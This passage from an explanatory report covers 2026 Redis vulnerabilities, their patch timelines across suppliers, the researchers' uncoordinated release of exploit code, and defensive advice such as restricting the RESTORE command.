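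Users of the 8.0 branch were worse off because they had to move to another branch to get the fixes, which is more work than installing a small update. endoflife.date lists 8.0 as receiving security support until 1 December 2026, but its last release, 8.0.6, dates from February. The Mail Archive's copy of the May advisory gives no fixed 8.0 version for the flaw that Xint Code found. Users who had added RedisBloom to an older branch themselves needed a separate update for the module, which Means says Redis published alongside its July releases.

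Many people get Redis from a hosting company or a Linux distributor, so they also have to wait for that supplier to provide a fix. The hosting company Clever Cloud acted quickly, publishing *Redis 8.8.1 is available (security update)* on 24 July, a day after the release, and *Redis 8.10.1 is available (security update)* (2026) on 19 August. But in both cases only new databases could start on the fixed version straight away. Existing customers had to migrate theirs, so anyone who missed the notice could easily have stayed on the old version.

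Linux distributors usually take longer because they tend to copy a fix into the older version they already ship and then test the result. Debian released its update for the Streams flaw on 9 August, 17 days after Redis's fix, according to Rapid7's copy of the record from MITRE. Red Hat released its first Streams fixes on 8 September, for versions 8, 9 and 10 of its Linux system.

| Supplier | Date of Streams fix | Days after Redis's fix |
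|---|---|---|
| Debian | 9 August | 17 |
| Red Hat, main versions | 8 September | 47 |
| Red Hat, last long-support editions | 22 September | 61 |

Red Hat had opened a file on the flaw on 25 July, the day MITRE published the record, and rated it high. Customers with long-support editions, which organisations choose so that their systems change as little as possible, waited longest. They had some protection because Red Hat builds its own copies of Redis, so an attacker would probably have had to adapt the published code to them.

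### Evidence of real attacks

As of 24 July, The Hacker News had found no reports of attacks. It had also checked CISA's catalogue of flaws known to be exploited, which did not list CVE-2026-25243 or CVE-2026-25589, the two May flaws most closely related to the July ones. The July fixes had come out only a day earlier, so it was too early to say much about what attackers would do with the code.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security noted that attacks using CVE-2026-25243 had been reported by October. That flaw, like the Streams flaw, requires a login and the RESTORE command, so the reports weaken the argument that these requirements deter attackers. They don't show that anyone used the Streams flaw.

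Red Hat's entry for the Streams flaw, last changed on 2 October, mentions no attacks, but such entries mainly track fixes. A lack of reports would also be weak evidence that no attacks occurred. According to @IT, the published exploits run the attacker's commands while the server keeps working, so a victim might notice nothing unusual.

### Publishing without telling Redis first

Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, the maintainer prepares a fix, and the details come out once users can protect themselves. Finders normally set a deadline so that the maintainer can't ignore the report indefinitely. The best-known deadline is Google Project Zero's 90 days. If the fix arrives within that time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install it. The deadline falls to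 seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

Shou's group gave Redis no time to respond before publishing, and none of the quoted posts explains why. The files carried a notice limiting their use to authorised testing, but that would not stop criminals from using them.

If the group had reported the flaws on 16 July, the day Moonshot released K3, and waited 90 days, the code would have come out on 14 October, after every fix in the tables above, including Red Hat's last. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of waiting, because some of those fixes would probably have arrived later without the public posts.

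Publication did the most harm to users who could not yet install a fix. People who got Redis directly waited a few days at most for the Streams and TDigest fixes. Red Hat's customers waited weeks for the Streams fix, as did everyone running open-source RedisBloom for the TopK fix. The researchers also published finished code with instructions, which removed most of the skilled work of attacking the same versions.

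One argument for publishing is that the flaws were not well-kept secrets. If other researchers had already found and reported them, criminals could have found them too. Shou's claim strengthens this argument. If K3 really needed only 27 minutes to find and exploit the TDigest flaw, anyone with access to the model might have done the same that week, and keeping quiet would have protected users for less time than it once did.

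However, the researchers apparently didn't know about the earlier reports. If Shou meant "zero-days" in the strict sense, the group thought Redis had no fix under way, which is when publishing working exploit code is most dangerous. The flaws had already been reported, which made the consequences milder, but that can't have been a reason for the decision to publish.

Publication sped up the Streams and TDigest fixes, though Redis did not say by how much. Without the posts, open-source users would also not have known in July that they were still waiting for a TopK fix, and so could not have taken precautions. But the pressure had limited effect on TopK, because the open-source fix still took another three weeks.

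A private report with a short deadline would probably have achieved most of this at much less risk. Redis shipped fixes for Streams and TDigest within days of the posts, so even a week's notice might have been enough for those two. In the meantime, the researchers could have announced their result and told users to restrict RESTORE without publishing the code. Fewer people would have believed them, but they could have let an outside expert run the code.

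If the researchers had reported the flaws privately, they would also have learned that all three were duplicates, which would have made their announcement less striking. Nothing shows that this influenced them, and they may simply have wanted to publish quickly. But they could have given notice with little inconvenience, so their decision is hard to defend, especially for TopK.

### What defenders could do

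The main advice was to install the fixed version for the branch in use. The Hacker News told administrators to check the exact version number, because "recently patched" was not enough for anyone whose latest updates were from May.

The official record alone could mislead users. MITRE lists the Streams flaw as affecting Redis "before 8.8.0", so a scanning tool that only compared version numbers would flag 8.6.5, which has the fix. It would also pass 8.8.0, which still has the TDigest and TopK flaws. In August, @IT advised users to upgrade to 8.8.0 or later and separately warned RedisBloom users, which was important because upgrading to 8.8.0 would not fix those flaws.

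Until a fix was available, the most useful step was to revoke RESTORE access for every account that didn't need it. Most applications can do without the command. The Hacker News says revoking access blocks both the Streams and TDigest exploits, and it should also stop the published TopK exploit, since that needs RESTORE too. For users of 8.8.1, this was the most direct protection against the TopK exploit until mid-August.

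Redis also recommended strong passwords, tight limits on who can connect, and keeping servers on trusted networks instead of the open internet. Means presented these measures as an addition to patching. Patching is still necessary because, for example, attackers can exploit the encrypted-connection flaw without logging in, and restricting RESTORE doesn't stop them. CISA lists 8.8.2 as the first fixed version in the 8.8 branch, so an administrator who installed 8.8.1 in July and didn't update again would have remained exposed.

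Testing a live server with the published exploits was a bad idea. According to @IT, the code is designed to leave some altered memory and stored keys behind, and its documentation warns against running certain ordinary commands afterwards. Checking the version number and account permissions is a safer way to find out whether a server is exposed.
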